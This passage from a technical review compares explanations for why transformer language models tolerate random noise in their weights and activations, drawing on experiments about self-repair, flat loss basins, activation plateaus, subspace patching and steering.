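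The team also tried to repair the damage by training small matrices added to a few layers at a time. On maths problems, these matrices did the most harm in the early layers that restoration had identified, apparently because changing an early layer disrupts the computation in every layer after it. This dependence between terms weakens the simple sum argument.

### Corrections in the text

A model that writes several sentences can also recover by restarting its answer partway through. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, added a direction for an unrelated topic to the residual stream at every token while models answered practical questions. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then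 explained probability. It restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 answers, while four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without the added direction, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers.

A control showed that the restart doesn't require the model to detect the disturbance inside its layers, since reading its own off-topic text is enough. The team gave the undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. Under steering, it corrected itself in 2–3% of cases, and about half of the corrections succeeded.

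The recovery after a correction is harder to explain. While the steering continued, answers that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for answers that began with on-topic text of matched length. The model's wording may give it better guidance, or the correction may set off some internal response. Either way, the recovery takes many tokens, so although it can protect the score of a long answer, it can't explain why adding noise to a layer barely changes the next token's probabilities.

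### Why equal amounts of noise do unequal harm

Redundancy is not the whole explanation, because models are far more sensitive to noise in some directions than in others, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim showed with rotations. The sum argument applies equally to noise in any direction, since the other layers' contributions remain in place whichever way the noise points. If nothing else were involved, the harm would depend mainly on the noise's length.

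Self-repair depends on what the experimenter disturbed. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads from GPT-2 small, which did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount but did not reveal the eight backups. A backup that compensates for one missing signal offers no general protection against random vectors of the same size. Random noise also removes nothing, so a later layer can help only by cancelling the noise.

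Patrawala and colleagues' analysis of the Jacobian shows how such cancellation can depend on direction. In the pairs of layers that oppose each other, the later layer's response was close to −1 times the input along many of the main directions of the earlier layer's output, which cancels a disturbance. Along others it was about +0.5 times the input, which enlarges a disturbance by half. These numbers cover only the part of the response along the disturbance, so a layer could cancel an error in one direction and write a new one in another. If this accounts for the unequal harm, the harm depends on how each layer responds to particular directions, and spare capacity in the other layers would not predict it.

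Redundancy is a weaker explanation for robustness when every layer is noisy, as in the LawZero dropout experiments, because no intact layer is left to compensate. In that case, the sum argument implies at most that independent errors partly cancel.

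## The view that training ends in a wide flat region of weights

The fourth view starts from noise in every layer at once and treats all of a model's weights as one point in a space with billions of dimensions. The loss at each point is like the height of a landscape. On this view, training leaves a large model in a wide basin, so most random steps from the trained weights change the loss little. Noise in one layer is a short step of this kind.

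### Noise in one layer as a short step

Suppose a model has P weights divided equally among L layers. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weight gives a noise vector with a squared length of about σ²P. Adding noise of the same size to only one layer gives a squared length of about σ²P/L. In a 32-layer model, the noise vector for one layer is therefore about 1/√32, or 18%, as long as the one for all layers.

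Near a minimum, small noise ε raises the loss by about ½ εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For independent noise, the average rise is

½ σ² (sum of the diagonal entries of H).

Each layer contributes its own entries to this sum, so in a model with L layers, noise in an average layer causes 1/L of the total rise in loss. Noise added to that layer alone can therefore be √L times as large per weight as noise added to every layer and cause the same rise. For 32 layers, that is about 5.7 times as large.

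The formula allows for large differences between layers. If the first layer accounts for half of the total curvature, noise in that layer does half of the total damage, however many other layers the model has. The flatness of the whole model therefore doesn't show which layers are fragile.

### How wide the basins are

Chen and colleagues measured performance along a line θ + αδ, where θ is the trained weights and every entry of δ is a random number with standard deviation 1, so α is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. They tested chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, school maths, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. They call this curve the most-case landscape, because different random directions gave nearly identical results.

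Qwen 2.5 7B kept exactly the same scores on knowledge (0.76) and maths (0.84) up to α = 0.0015. Coding was more fragile:

| Noise in each weight (α) | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0015 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Larger models had wider basins. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-weight model had no clear flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

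The width of the safety basin is uncertain because the paper's figures for Qwen 2.5 7B are inconsistent. In one measurement, the refusal score stays constant only up to α = 0.001, but in a statistical test elsewhere in the paper, more than 90% of random directions are inside the basin at α = 0.01. Scoring each answer as right or wrong also makes the basin's edges look sharper.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much robustness the view can explain. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, so noise of 0.0015 in every weight has about the same norm as noise of 0.008 in the weights of one average layer. The gate matrix in Llama 3.1 8B that Aizpurua and colleagues listed has a typical weight of 0.014. If Qwen's weights are of similar size, flatness predicts that one layer can tolerate noise about half as large as its weights, but not that the model can work without the layer.

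### Random directions and the worst direction

Chen and colleagues also studied what they call the worst-case landscape. They searched for the most harmful direction by using gradient steps to raise the loss, keeping the change the same length as the random noise. In all three models, every capability collapsed at the smallest step they tested.

A basin can be flat in nearly all random directions while the loss still rises steeply in a particular one. Random noise can miss that direction because it spreads over billions of dimensions. With 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, the noise vector has a length of about 250, but its component along any one chosen direction is typically only about 0.003. The worst-case search put the whole length into one harmful direction, about 80,000 times the typical component of random noise there.

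Changes from fine-tuning fell between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues scaled them to the same length as the random noise, the change from Qwen 2.5 7B to its developers' long-context version behaved much like noise. The basin was narrower along the change from one pass over a general instruction dataset. Moving the weights in the direction found by ten training steps on harmful examples quickly destroyed refusals but left the other skills intact.

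They then proved a bound that links the two landscapes. Let G(θ) be the average score, between 0 and 1, of a model whose weights are θ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any other weights θ′,

G(θ′) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide basin means that G(θ) stays high for a large σ, so the bound decays slowly with distance in every direction, including the worst one.

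With σ = 0.003 and G(θ) = 0.9, which Chen and colleagues report for Qwen's refusals, the bound guarantees a score of 0.61 after a move of length 0.003 and 0.24 after a move of 0.006. These moves are tiny compared with a typical training step. Adam, a common training method, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 a single step can move 7 billion weights by a total length of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and at this basin width it gives no useful information about ordinary fine-tuning. It also applies to the average score of noisy copies, not to the original model's own score.

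### Training that widens the basin

Basins grow during pretraining. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained Llama-type models with 93 and 170 million weights and plotted the loss along the same random direction at successive checkpoints. The curvature was very low before training, rose sharply after the first update, and then fell as the loss curve along the random direction widened. Because they plotted the loss itself, right-or-wrong scoring can't explain the widening.

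The low curvature before training shows that flatness alone is not a sign of a good model. An untrained network predicts badly with or without a small change to its weights, so the change hardly affects its loss.

Later in training, the batch size (the amount of text used for each update) controlled the width of the basin. In the experiments, batches of 0.49 million tokens led to wider basins than batches of 7.8 million, while larger batches led to deeper basins, with lower loss. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and in Zhou and colleagues' theory this noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, with a strength proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. On this account, training would favour weights that tolerate noise because its own updates are noisy.

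How the width of the region changes during training depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that the loss landscape along the direction of the training updates first sharpened, until the loss began to fall more slowly, and then flattened considerably, especially in larger models.

Developers can also widen a basin deliberately. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model with 127 million weights, adding fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights for each training example. They computed the gradient at the noisy weights and applied it to the clean ones. The model learned more slowly than with ordinary training at first, but the gap gradually narrowed. The finished model withstood more weight noise and, after fine-tuning on instructions, lost less of its earlier ability than models trained in three other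 ways. One of these, sharpness-aware minimisation, protects against the worst nearby direction instead of the average one. Adding noise during training produced tolerance that the ordinary model lacked, but the experiment covered only a model size at which basins are normally weak.

Training can also add tolerance to noise in the input. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) ran each training text X through the model a second time after replacing some of its tokens at random, which gives Y. They added to the loss the penalty

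−γ Σ_i M(X)_i M(Y)_i,

where M(X)_i is the probability that the model assigns to output i and γ sets the strength. The penalty rewards the model for giving similar predictions for both versions. On a modular addition task, the model began to generalise after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. On a small collection of Wikipedia text, it reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps, and its tolerance stayed high while that of the ordinary model declined.

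This evidence concerns changes to tokens, not weights. The two kinds of tolerance can move in opposite directions, since the ordinary model became less stable to token changes during training, while the basins in Zhou and colleagues' models widened.

### Nearby weights that perform better

If a basin were flat for every task, every nearby model would do equally well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many nearby models do better on particular tasks. They measured the share of random perturbations that raise a model's score s by at least a margin m:

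density(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where ε is Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 in every weight. Across Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this density rose steadily with size. For some tasks, most perturbations improved the score. Near untrained weights, improvements were so rare that random search achieved almost nothing.

The improved models were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed models on each of seven tasks in maths, coding, story writing and chemistry. The larger the original model, the less the rankings agreed, so a perturbation that helped with one task often hurt another. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood of weights containing such specialists a thicket.

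Their procedure, RandOpt, uses these specialists without computing any gradients:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to the trained weights N times, to make N models.
2. Score every model on a small set of training questions.
3. Keep the K best models.
4. Answer each new question by a majority vote of the K models.

With N = 2,000 and K = 50, this method gave OLMo 3 7B 70% accuracy on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The process took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors in parallel. In most settings the method matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute, though it needs 50 models to answer each question.

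Part of the gain comes from the vote. Keeping only the best model worked much less well, and voting also raised the accuracy of the standard methods on Countdown to about 79%. Another part comes from how the answers are written. Gan and Isola broke down the result of Qwen 2.5 3B on 1,319 school maths problems, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. On 19.0% of the problems, RandOpt corrected only the form of the answer, because the original model had found the right number but written it in a way the checker rejected. On another 12.3%, it corrected a wrong number, which is better evidence of changed reasoning. The vote lost only 0.7% of the problems that the original had answered correctly.

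A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests when thickets appear. They trained networks to continue one-dimensional curves and tested them on a straight line. Adding noise to the weights of an untrained network hardly changed its output. In a network trained on several kinds of curve, different perturbations produced different continuations of the line, some of which fitted it well. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so no perturbation could help. The flat-region view best describes the network trained only on straight lines, while large language models resemble the one trained on several kinds of curve.

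Noise with σ = 0.005 changes what a model does, even though the average loss can stay flat. In Chen and colleagues' test, it halved Qwen 2.5 7B's coding score. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of its parts sum to zero, but the individual gradients need not be zero. A small step can therefore improve one skill and worsen another while the total barely changes. For this reason, Gan and Isola argue that a flat pretraining loss is compatible with steep losses on individual tasks.

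### Why a random step can help

Random search in billions of dimensions should seem hopeless, since a random vector is nearly at right angles to any useful direction. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, explain why it can still work. Suppose a small change δ in the weights improves the score by a · δ, where a is a fixed vector. If the entries of δ are independent with standard deviation σ, then a · δ has a standard deviation of

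σ ‖a‖,

which does not depend on the number of weights. The angle between δ and a gets closer to 90 degrees as the dimension grows, but δ also gets longer, and the two effects cancel.

The expected gain of the best of N draws grows roughly as σ‖a‖√(2 ln N). The best of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Selecting for a has no effect on average on a skill whose direction is perpendicular to a, and the typical accidental change to that skill doesn't grow with N.

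The theorem holds only while the score changes in proportion to the noise. To find that range, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the losses at θ + σδ and θ − σδ. Half the difference between the two losses measures the linear part, and curvature appears as a rise in their average above the original loss. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the linear part dominated at about σ = 0.0001, and larger noise raised the loss in every direction tested. Inside the linear range, the search improved accuracy on a set of yes/no questions by roughly 10 points. On a set of easy science questions, it found nothing useful because curvature dominated at every noise level.

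That noise level is 50 times smaller than the one in the thicket experiments. Gan and Isola found few gains in models of this size, so larger models may have a wider linear range. But the theorem does not yet explain gains at σ = 0.005.

The useful directions also change as the weights move. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a small transformer on four tasks, made it forget one by overtraining it on another, and then retrained it on all four. They computed the subspace that held most of the forgotten task's gradient, once before retraining and again 100 steps into it. The overlap between the two subspaces was between 0.12 and 0.17, where 1 means they are identical. Random search over all the weights improved accuracy on the forgotten task by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a search restricted to the directions of the first few retraining steps.

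The gradient's small effective rank was clear in small models but not in Qwen 7B, where random vectors of the same length had the same effective rank. However many steep directions there are, flatness measured at one set of weights describes only nearby weights. The steep directions may change after a little more training.

### Moving one layer at a time

Researchers also study basins by measuring the loss along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks, W₁ and W₂. The loss at the midpoint, ½W₁ + ½W₂, is often much higher than at either end. The excess over the average loss of the two ends is called a barrier. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) moved only one layer's weights to the midpoint and kept the rest of the network as it was.

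In an 18-layer image classifier, averaging all the layers of two models produced a barrier of about 2.3 at the end of training, while averaging any single layer produced one of at most about 0.2. In a 12-layer GPT-type model, averaging a single layer mostly produced no barrier. The exceptions were some early layers, when the two models had different starting weights and small learning rates, and the last layer, when it shared its weights with the input embedding. Smaller Pythia models had a barrier at the last layer even without this sharing.

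Adilova and colleagues proved that in networks without nonlinearities, the squared error is convex along a line in one layer's weights, because the output is linear in any single weight matrix when the others are fixed. The error at the midpoint of the line therefore can't exceed the average of the errors at its two ends. The proof does not apply to transformers, which have nonlinearities, but it shows how the loss can be simple in each layer's weights and complicated in all of them together.

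They then compared two kinds of change of equal length in vision transformers, which process images. One moved a weight matrix towards its counterpart in a second trained network, and the other moved it in a random direction. In one pair of networks, replacing the first attention matrix with its counterpart raised the training loss from almost 0 to 3.9, while a random change of the same length left it near 0. In the image classifier, the layers most sensitive to moves towards another network were those that Zhang, Bengio and Singer had identified as critical using resets.

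The same experiment tests the arithmetic for one layer. Random noise with the same norm as the difference between the two networks' weights raised the loss to 3.3 when added to all the weights at once. With noise in one matrix at a time, the loss stayed at or below 0.1 for every matrix except the one that first encodes the image, where it reached 1.3. Noise in one matrix was mostly harmless, as the view predicts. But the separate increases add up to less than the increase from noise in all the matrices together, so with noise of this size, errors in different layers make each other worse and the quadratic formula no longer holds.

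Adilova and colleagues saved checkpoints of two small digit classifiers during training and took the subspace that contains all of them. Noise inside this subspace raised the test loss less than noise at right angles to it. They suggest that training flattens only the directions it explores. In a large model, almost every dimension lies outside the training path, so random directions in these basins would mostly be unexplored, yet they are flat. The digit classifiers had only three hidden layers, which may explain the difference.

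### Measuring flatness by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the flatness of a minimum by a volume. Take the weights close to the minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like

ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A smaller λ means that more of the surrounding weights fit equally well.

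With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can vary freely and the area shrinks like √ε, so λ = ½. A loss of w₁⁴ gives λ = ¼, because it is flatter than a parabola near its minimum. The Hessian is zero at that minimum, so unlike λ, it does not distinguish w₁⁴ from a completely flat loss.

But λ does not measure how much noise a model tolerates. The losses w₁² + w₂² and 100(w₁² + w₂²) both have λ = 1, but noise a tenth as large raises the second by the same amount. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under smooth local changes of coordinates, while the width of a basin does not. λ depends on how many directions constrain the model and how they do so, which makes it closer to an effective number of weights than to a radius.

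An exploratory study of GPT-2 small applied the idea to single directions in the residual stream at layer 9. For each direction, the researchers estimated how far the weights could vary without changing how strongly the text activates it, counting only activations above a threshold. They compared 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder with 500 random ones. The average estimate was 60.7 for the autoencoder directions and 21.9 for the random ones, and a single cut-off separated the two groups with an error of 0.4%. When they measured the effect on the model's output instead, the averages were 52.7 and 47.8, and the error was 8.5%.

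The weights therefore constrain an autoencoder direction more tightly than a random one, which fits the idea that the model has learned to compute it. This result doesn't show that either kind of direction tolerates noise in a layer. Random directions are also a weak comparison, since real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The estimates come from a sampling method whose settings the researchers chose by hand, and they had to change the loss function to stop the calculation from diverging.

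For whole models, researchers have mostly used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to study training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that changes in LLC estimates for transformers coincide with known stages in the development of the model's internal structure. It adds that researchers have so far matched these changes to events only after training and have not predicted one.

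### Explanation or restatement

One objection to this view is that it is circular. "Random noise in the weights barely changes the loss" and "the loss is flat in random directions" describe the same measurement. A flat region doesn't explain a model's robustness to noise if that robustness is the only evidence for the flat region.

The width of a basin in absolute units also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU feedforward layer, multiplying W_in by 10 and dividing W_out by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but noise of a fixed size in W_out then changes the layer's output ten times as much. Measuring noise relative to the scale of each matrix removes this dependence.

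The view makes predictions beyond the measurement it started from. A single layer should on average tolerate about √L times as much noise as all L layers perturbed together, at least while the noise is small. Models trained with smaller batches or higher learning rates should tolerate more weight noise. A wider basin should also reduce forgetting in later fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues found this reduction in their 127-million-weight model. If gradient noise widens the basin during training, the view also explains why trained models tolerate noise, rather than only describing that they do.

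The flat-region view does not explain how a particular model achieves its flatness. Weights that act strongly on only a few directions would make the loss flat under most random perturbations, as would later layers that remove small errors. The view is therefore compatible with the other explanations, which are not always compatible with each other.

The flat-region view applies most clearly to noise in weights. A model that tolerates noise in a weight matrix also tolerates the error this noise causes in the activations, but the reverse does not follow. Activation noise that changes from token to token does not correspond to any single change in the weights, so a flat region gives no direct guarantee against it.

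## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that modest random noise in one layer does little harm, so repeating that measurement can't tell them apart. More useful experiments vary the kind of noise, follow a disturbance from layer to layer, or check whether a subspace that can change the output is one the model normally uses.

### Which random directions to compare with

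How robust a model looks depends on the noise. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small along five kinds of direction:

| Direction | How they built it | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | A random vector | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | A synthetic activation minus the original | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | One synthetic activation minus another | No |
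| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real mixture | One real activation minus another, neither of them the original | No |

Both difference directions changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did. If the original and new activations are equally long and at right angles, half of the squared length of a push along their difference comes from removing the original. Among the directions without this flaw, isotropic noise did the least harm, and the two mixtures did about the same amount.

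Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards real activations change the output sooner than pushes towards synthetic ones. Both kinds of push subtracted the original activation, and the gap nearly closed when Lee and Heimersheim removed the subtraction. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier post saying that he was less confident in the result and that the baseline might largely explain it. The note doesn't cover the activation plateaus, for which the evidence comes from comparing real and synthetic starting points.

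The choice of noise had also created an apparent anomaly with sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions far more than an isotropic perturbation of the same length. With the mixtures as the comparison, the difference mostly shrank, by amounts that varied across layers.

The weakness of isotropic noise follows from a short calculation. For a small disturbance δ, the KL divergence is about ½ δᵀGδ, where the matrix G gives the output's sensitivity to each direction. Averaged over noise with covariance Σ, this is

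½ trace(GΣ).

In an example with two directions of sensitivity 9 and 1, isotropic noise with a total variance of 1 puts half its variance in each direction, so its expected effect is ½ × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.5. If real activations have 90% of their variance along the more sensitive direction, covariance-matched noise with the same total variance gives ½ × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) = 4.1. If they have only 10% along that direction, it gives 0.9. Covariance-matched noise therefore has a larger effect than isotropic noise only when activations vary more along the more sensitive directions.

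A model's output is often, but not always, more sensitive to changes in the directions where its states vary most. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compared changes within the subspace of those directions with random changes of equal length. The changes within the subspace moved the token scores 1.3 to 11.7 times as much as the random changes in nine models, but only 0.98 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B. Covariance-matched noise could therefore mislead a researcher trying to find the directions that Llama 3.1 8B uses.

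Isotropic noise is the fair comparison for questions about hardware error, because there is no reason to expect such error to follow the distribution of the activations. Covariance-matched noise is better for testing whether a model treats a particular direction specially, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) ran ten such controls alongside its interventions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter control, adjusting the length of a random perturbation until it changes the output as much as the intervention under test. That control suits a study of whether models can report a disturbance, but it would be useless for explaining robustness because it equalises the change in output, which is the effect to be explained.

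### Changing a vector's direction or its length

Even pushes of equal length can do very different amounts of harm. Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared two ways of moving an activation h by a distance δ. One stretches or shrinks h by the factor 1 ± δ/‖h‖. The other keeps its length and rotates it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

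θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

They used Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers and typical activation lengths of 15 to 25, and perturbed every token at each of layers 8 to 15. The loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences was 4.107 nats without noise. It rose as follows:

| Distance δ | Rise in loss after changing the length | Rise in loss after changing the direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
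| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The order reversed on a test of grammar, in which the model should assign a higher probability to "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs". At δ = 5, changing the length lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing the direction lowered it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Sai Teja connect this with a weak correlation (0.14) between an activation's length and its word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, three quarters of which disappeared when the length was changed.

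Normalisation can explain why small length changes do little harm, because it cancels them in the next layer's input. But isotropic noise changes almost only the direction, so normalisation does not explain robustness to it.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, however. The ratio was also large in OPT 1.3B, about 33 at δ = 2, but in TinyLlama 1.1B the result reversed, and changing the length did about five times as much damage at small distances. Vardhan and Sai Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses a different normalisation, RMSNorm. But RMSNorm also cancels any overall stretching of its input.

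These numbers come from adding noise to eight layers, so they don't measure the tolerance of a single layer. At δ = 5, the rotated stream was 35.9 away from the clean one at layer 15 and 123.8 away at the last layer. For changes in length, the distances were 12.7 and 38.9. Eight independent errors of length 5 would add up to about 14 without amplification. By layer 15, the changes in length had therefore barely been amplified, while the error from rotations was about 2.5 times what accumulation alone would produce. After layer 15, the two errors grew by similar factors, 3.4 for rotations and 3.1 for changes in length, so most of the difference between them arose while noise was still being added.

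Vardhan and Sai Teja also restored the clean attention outputs in the perturbed model, which recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2% of the loss caused by changes in length. Restoring the clean normalised inputs instead recovered 13.7% and 29.9%. Most of the damage passed through other parts of the model, probably including the feedforward layers. They acknowledge that perturbations of equal length are not necessarily equally important, because a model responds much more to some directions than to others.

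### The perturbed layer or the layers after it

If a layer ignores most of its input directions, the disturbance should already be small in that layer's output. If later layers suppress noise, it should fade gradually on its way through the model. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, tested this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token and moved that token's activation in small steps from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. At later layers they measured

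d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where x is the activation at some step and A and B are the activations for the two unaltered prompts. If the layers in between were linear and the steps followed a straight line, d would rise evenly from 0 to 1. A plateau appears as a flat stretch near 0, a jump, and a flat stretch near 1.

The curves became flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with each layer after the injection. Shinkle and Heimersheim also moved the injection point while keeping the number of layers between injection and measurement fixed. The number of layers mattered most, though early layers sharpened the curves somewhat more than late ones did.

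A small effect in each layer is enough to remove the noise. Suppose each layer multiplies the logarithm of d/(1 − d) by 1.1. A point 40% of the way from A to B (d = 0.4) would be at 26% after 10 layers and below 0.1% after 30. An experimenter who examined one layer at a time might therefore miss the effect.

To find what causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of all the attention layers, or of all the feedforward layers, at their averages over all the steps. Freezing attention barely changed the curves, while freezing the feedforward outputs removed the plateaus entirely. Attention could also have produced plateaus, because its softmax pushes low scores towards zero. The plateaus remained in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The Jacobians of the feedforward layers were small on the plateaus and spiked at the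 boundary between them, where many neurons also switched on or off.

The freezing result shows that plateaus require feedforward layers that respond to the change, but it does not show that these layers cancel errors. Freezing their outputs removes most of the nonlinear computation at that token, so we would expect a nearly straight curve whether or not the layers normally cancel errors. The experiment also moved between two real activations, and a sharp boundary between two predictions is not the same as tolerance of random noise.

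In Heimersheim's earlier test with GPT-2 small, the gap between real and synthetic directions disappeared at the last layer, which supports the same conclusion. But that gap depended on the flawed comparison, so the test is now weaker evidence.

Even so, the few-directions view doesn't easily explain these curves, because a chain of linear layers can't produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. Either the sensitive directions change along the way, or the feedforward layers respond only above a threshold.

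### Directions that matter only when someone disturbs them

Suppose noise inside a small subspace ruins a model's predictions, and noise outside it does nothing. It is tempting to conclude that the model computes with that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why a similar inference can fail. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces the activation's component along a direction v with its value from another input:

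patched = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v.

If the output changes as though the second input's information had arrived, v seems to carry that information.

One example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with x but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

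For the input x = 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching from x = 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), because the two inputs' components along v differ by 4/√2. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the signal, although it left the third unit unchanged. The output changed because the variation in the disconnected unit activated the dormant one.

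Noise can mislead in the same way, and more directly. Noise of length 1 changes the output by 1 along the third unit, by 1.41 along v, and by 2 along the dormant unit, so the output is most sensitive to a direction the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that the feedforward part of layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov's team used gradient descent to search that part's hidden activations for a direction that carries the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one.

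| What they patched | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| The whole feedforward activation | −8% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that W_out ignores | 13.5% |

W_out maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it sends at least 2,304 independent directions to zero, leaving many possible disconnected directions. A search over 100 directions at once gave a similar pattern, with a 62% reduction that fell to 17% when the patch treated the parts W_out ignores separately. In the residual stream, however, the best direction's effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% after a comparable removal.

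They then repeated the search in a feedforward layer with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual length. To keep the model working, they left the real layer in place and added only the difference that the patch made to the random layer's output. The search found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained layer. The existence of such a direction therefore depends more on where the layer sits in the model than on what it learned.

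Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about distributed representations and note that the patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They also apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which clearly carries the signal. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would wrongly reject this unit.

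That 20% depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. If the patch replaces everything along that direction, the output changes from 1 to 5. But a full patch along the illusory direction has the same effect, because the toy network's output depends on only one combination of its hidden units. The toy example therefore doesn't show whether the test works. The random-weights result is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on this test.

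A result from larger models also shows that a model can be sensitive to directions it makes little use of. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* identified the 128 directions at a model's middle layer along which the gradient of the loss varies most. Deleting them changed the predictions by only 0.06 nats in Mistral 7B and 0.20 in Qwen3 14B, whereas keeping only them changed the predictions by 5 to 10 nats. In the GPT-2 family, deleting them changed the predictions more than keeping only them did. The study estimated the directions in the larger models from only 200 texts, and they changed when it used half of the texts, so they may be a poor estimate of the most sensitive ones. A noise experiment on such a subspace still needs to check that real activations vary inside it and that the model needs this variation.

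### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out predictions for four comparisons. The entries for the flat-region view are sparse because that view says little about activations.

| Comparison | Few directions | Noise suppression | Other layers compensate | Flat region of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise and activation noise | Weight noise is harmless only if the matrix stretches real inputs more than random ones, or later layers ignore the error | Similar tolerance for both, once they cause equal errors in the layer's output | Protection when an output is lost, little when an error is added | Tolerance of weight noise, no guarantee for noise that varies by token |
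| Trained and untrained models | The sensitive subspace narrows in training | Plateaus appear in training | The sum over layers is there from the start, self-repair develops in training | Both can be flat, but an untrained model has little performance to lose |
| Pure and mixed directions | Mixtures follow an ellipse between the pure directions | A pure feature direction acts sooner than a mixture | No clear prediction | No prediction |
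| Noise inside and outside the subspace | Nearly all the harm comes from inside, at every noise level | Noise outside is harmless up to a threshold, then harm rises steeply | Little difference | No prediction for activations |

To compare weight noise and activation noise fairly, an experimenter can add a random matrix E to a layer's weights and record the resulting error Ex at every token, where x is the layer's input. A second run keeps the original weights and adds the recorded errors to the layer's output, shuffled among the tokens. Both runs contain the same errors, but in the second run an error no longer depends on the input at its token. If the two runs harm the model's performance equally, the layer's tolerance of weight noise needs no explanation specific to weights.

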